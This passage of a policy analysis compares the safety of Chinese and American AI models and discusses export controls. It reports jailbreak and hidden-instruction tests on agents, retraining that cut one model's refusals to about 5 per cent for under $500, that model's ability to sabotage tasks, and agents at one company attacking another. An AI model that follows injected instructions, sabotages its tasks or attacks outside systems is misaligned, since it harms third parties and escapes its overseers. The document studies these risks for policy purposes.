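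Tests of the models themselves are more direct evidence. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer, by hiding malicious instructions in the material they worked on. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as the American ones.

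CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, and Lutnick used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. These are reasons for others to repeat the tests, which they can do because DeepSeek publishes its weights. The gap is too large to be explained by small choices in the test design. Still, a single jailbreak shows only how a model responds to one kind of attack, and R1-0528 was several months older than some of its American rivals.

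In April 2026 independent researchers reported on Kimi K2.5, a newer open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released without a safety evaluation. They found that it was about as capable as leading American models on questions whose answers could help someone make biological, chemical or other weapons, but refused far fewer of them. It was weaker than those models at finding and exploiting software flaws on its own. It also showed a worrying ability to sabotage tasks, though no sign of long-term malicious goals. The researchers then retrained the model for less than $500 in computing costs, which cut its refusals on a standard set of harmful requests from 100 per cent to about 5 per cent.

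The retraining result would probably apply to many open-weight models, including American ones. A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for abuse and close the account of someone who keeps asking for help with a pathogen. That ability matters more than one would think from the refusal rates alone. If a model complied with 8 per cent of malicious requests and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have an 81 per cent chance of at least one success. The American figure of 8 per cent is therefore reassuring mainly if the company notices the first few attempts and stops the rest.

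Weak safety practices aren't limited to Chinese companies. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded eight developers on their safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu got grades in the D range, as did the American companies Meta and xAI. Judging by these grades, a policy aimed only at Chinese companies would miss some careless American ones.

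This evidence shows more clearly that Chinese models are easier to misuse than that their developers are more likely to lose control of them. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks, which is a worry about misuse. The most serious known loss of control happened at an American company, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. American companies have more capable models, so they may meet such problems first, and they may also be more likely to report them. The record therefore doesn't support assuming that American developers are either better or worse at keeping control of their models.

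### What Chinese rules and institutions ask for

Chinese companies also face legal duties that American ones don't. A technical standard from 2024 gives developers a good idea of what officials expect in the security assessment before a public release. The standard lists 31 risks, and a company must write at least 2,000 test questions to cover them. In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company also needs a separate set of questions that the model should decline, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those sampled.

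CAISI's results can be reconciled with the Chinese standard, which mostly tests how a model answers ordinary questions, whereas CAISI's testers were trying to get around the model's safeguards. A model can refuse 95 per cent of plain requests and comply with 94 per cent of the same requests under a jailbreak. The standard also mentions longer-term dangers, including models that deceive people or copy themselves, but doesn't set a passing score for them. The assessment covers services for the Chinese public, so it does little about someone in another country who downloads the weights.

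The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, is much closer to what American safety researchers ask for. It covers misuse in cyberattacks and biology as well as loss of control. For each danger it describes a "yellow line", where a developer should add safeguards, and a "red line", where the developer should stop until it has reduced the risk. The laboratory then tested a range of Chinese and American models. None crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers couldn't rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry.

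These results are from 2025 and are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The framework is also voluntary, and the Shanghai laboratory isn't one of China's main commercial developers. A pledge from December 2024 has wider support. In it, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, promised to test their models for dangers and to be more open about them. Few of them have published any results, so not all seem to have kept the second promise.

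Concordia AI's surveys of AI safety in China suggest that interest is growing faster than practice. Its 2025 report found that Chinese researchers were publishing more than twice as many technical papers on frontier AI safety as a year earlier. Some of these researchers could help a Chinese developer that wanted to be careful, and they would be natural partners for American researchers. The view that the controls antagonize China deserves the most weight here, because these researchers need approval from universities and officials who may become suspicious of American partners as the controls tighten.

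The controls also don't reward Chinese companies for being careful. In May 2024 Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which developers promise to set limits on the risks they will accept. Eight months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security put Zhipu on its trade blacklist for helping to modernise the Chinese military. The accusation may well be right, and a safety pledge is no defence against it, but other Chinese companies would still learn that signing safety commitments does nothing to protect their supply of chips.

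### If China restricts its own model weights

Beijing may also be moving towards export controls of its own. Reports in 2026 described steps to restrict the export of Chinese model weights. China has the legal tools to do this. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to its list of controlled technologies, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok.

A Chinese restriction on publishing open-weight models would probably have the same mixture of motives as the American chip controls. Chinese officials might want to keep valuable technology from foreign competitors, stop foreigners from buying promising companies, or prevent criminals from using Chinese models. Whatever the motive, the restriction could have a large effect on nonproliferation, because it could prevent the release of a dangerous open-weight model, which chip controls can only delay.

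The United States and China might find it easier to agree to keep their own companies from publishing the most dangerous models than to agree on chips. A chip deal requires the United States to give China something it could use to catch up. With a limit on publishing, neither government would have to hand anything over, and each could check public download sites to see whether the other's companies were complying. Thieves could still steal private weights, and the two governments would have to agree on which models were too dangerous to publish.

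China would give up more under the agreement, because publishing models is one of the main ways its companies win foreign users. The agreement would also make Chinese models harder for outsiders to evaluate. CAISI could test DeepSeek's model, and independent researchers could test Kimi K2.5, without permission from anyone in China because the companies had published the weights. If China kept its best models private, foreign testers would need access from the developers and approval from Beijing.
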